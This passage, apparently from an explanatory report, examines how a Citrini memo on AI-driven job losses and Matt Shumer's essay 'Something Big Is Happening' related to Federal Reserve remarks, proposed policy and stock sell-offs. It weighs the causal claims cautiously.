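Central bankers were discussing related problems, but not necessarily because of Citrini. MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI* put a warning about job losses from Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, next to long extracts from the memo. The blogger paired them, so the post does not show that Cook had read the memo. That Monday, another governor, Christopher Waller, said his March vote on interest rates would depend on February's employment figures.

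No law or regulation seems to have followed. The memo describes two fictional bills, one to support displaced workers, funded partly by a tax on the computing used to run AI, and one to give the public a share of AI's profits. If a real bill combined those ideas in the same way, it would be worth checking whether the memo influenced it, though economists had proposed taxes on automation long before the memo.

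The memo might have had an effect without government action. In its scenario, boards respond to falling share prices by cutting staff and buying AI, so a scenario that lowered share prices for long enough could help bring about the events it describes. The fall in prices on one Monday was too brief to do this.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, had posted an essay with this title on X in the week of 9 February. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet noticed the coronavirus. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job and that other office workers would soon have the same experience. He advised readers to save money and practise with the best models every day. The post drew tens of millions of views, more than Linas counted for Citrini's.

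Gary Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data showing that the new models could build complex software without mistakes. Shumer had cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but the best-known of these require a model to succeed only half the time, which is not enough for most paid work.

No senior official seems to have answered Shumer in public the way Yared answered Citrini. Shumer named no listed companies for investors to sell, so reporters had less reason to ask the White House about him. But the sell-off of 12 February came later in the same week as his essay, and the S&P 500 fell further that day than it did after Citrini's memo. Someone relying on dates alone could conclude that his essay caused the sell-off.
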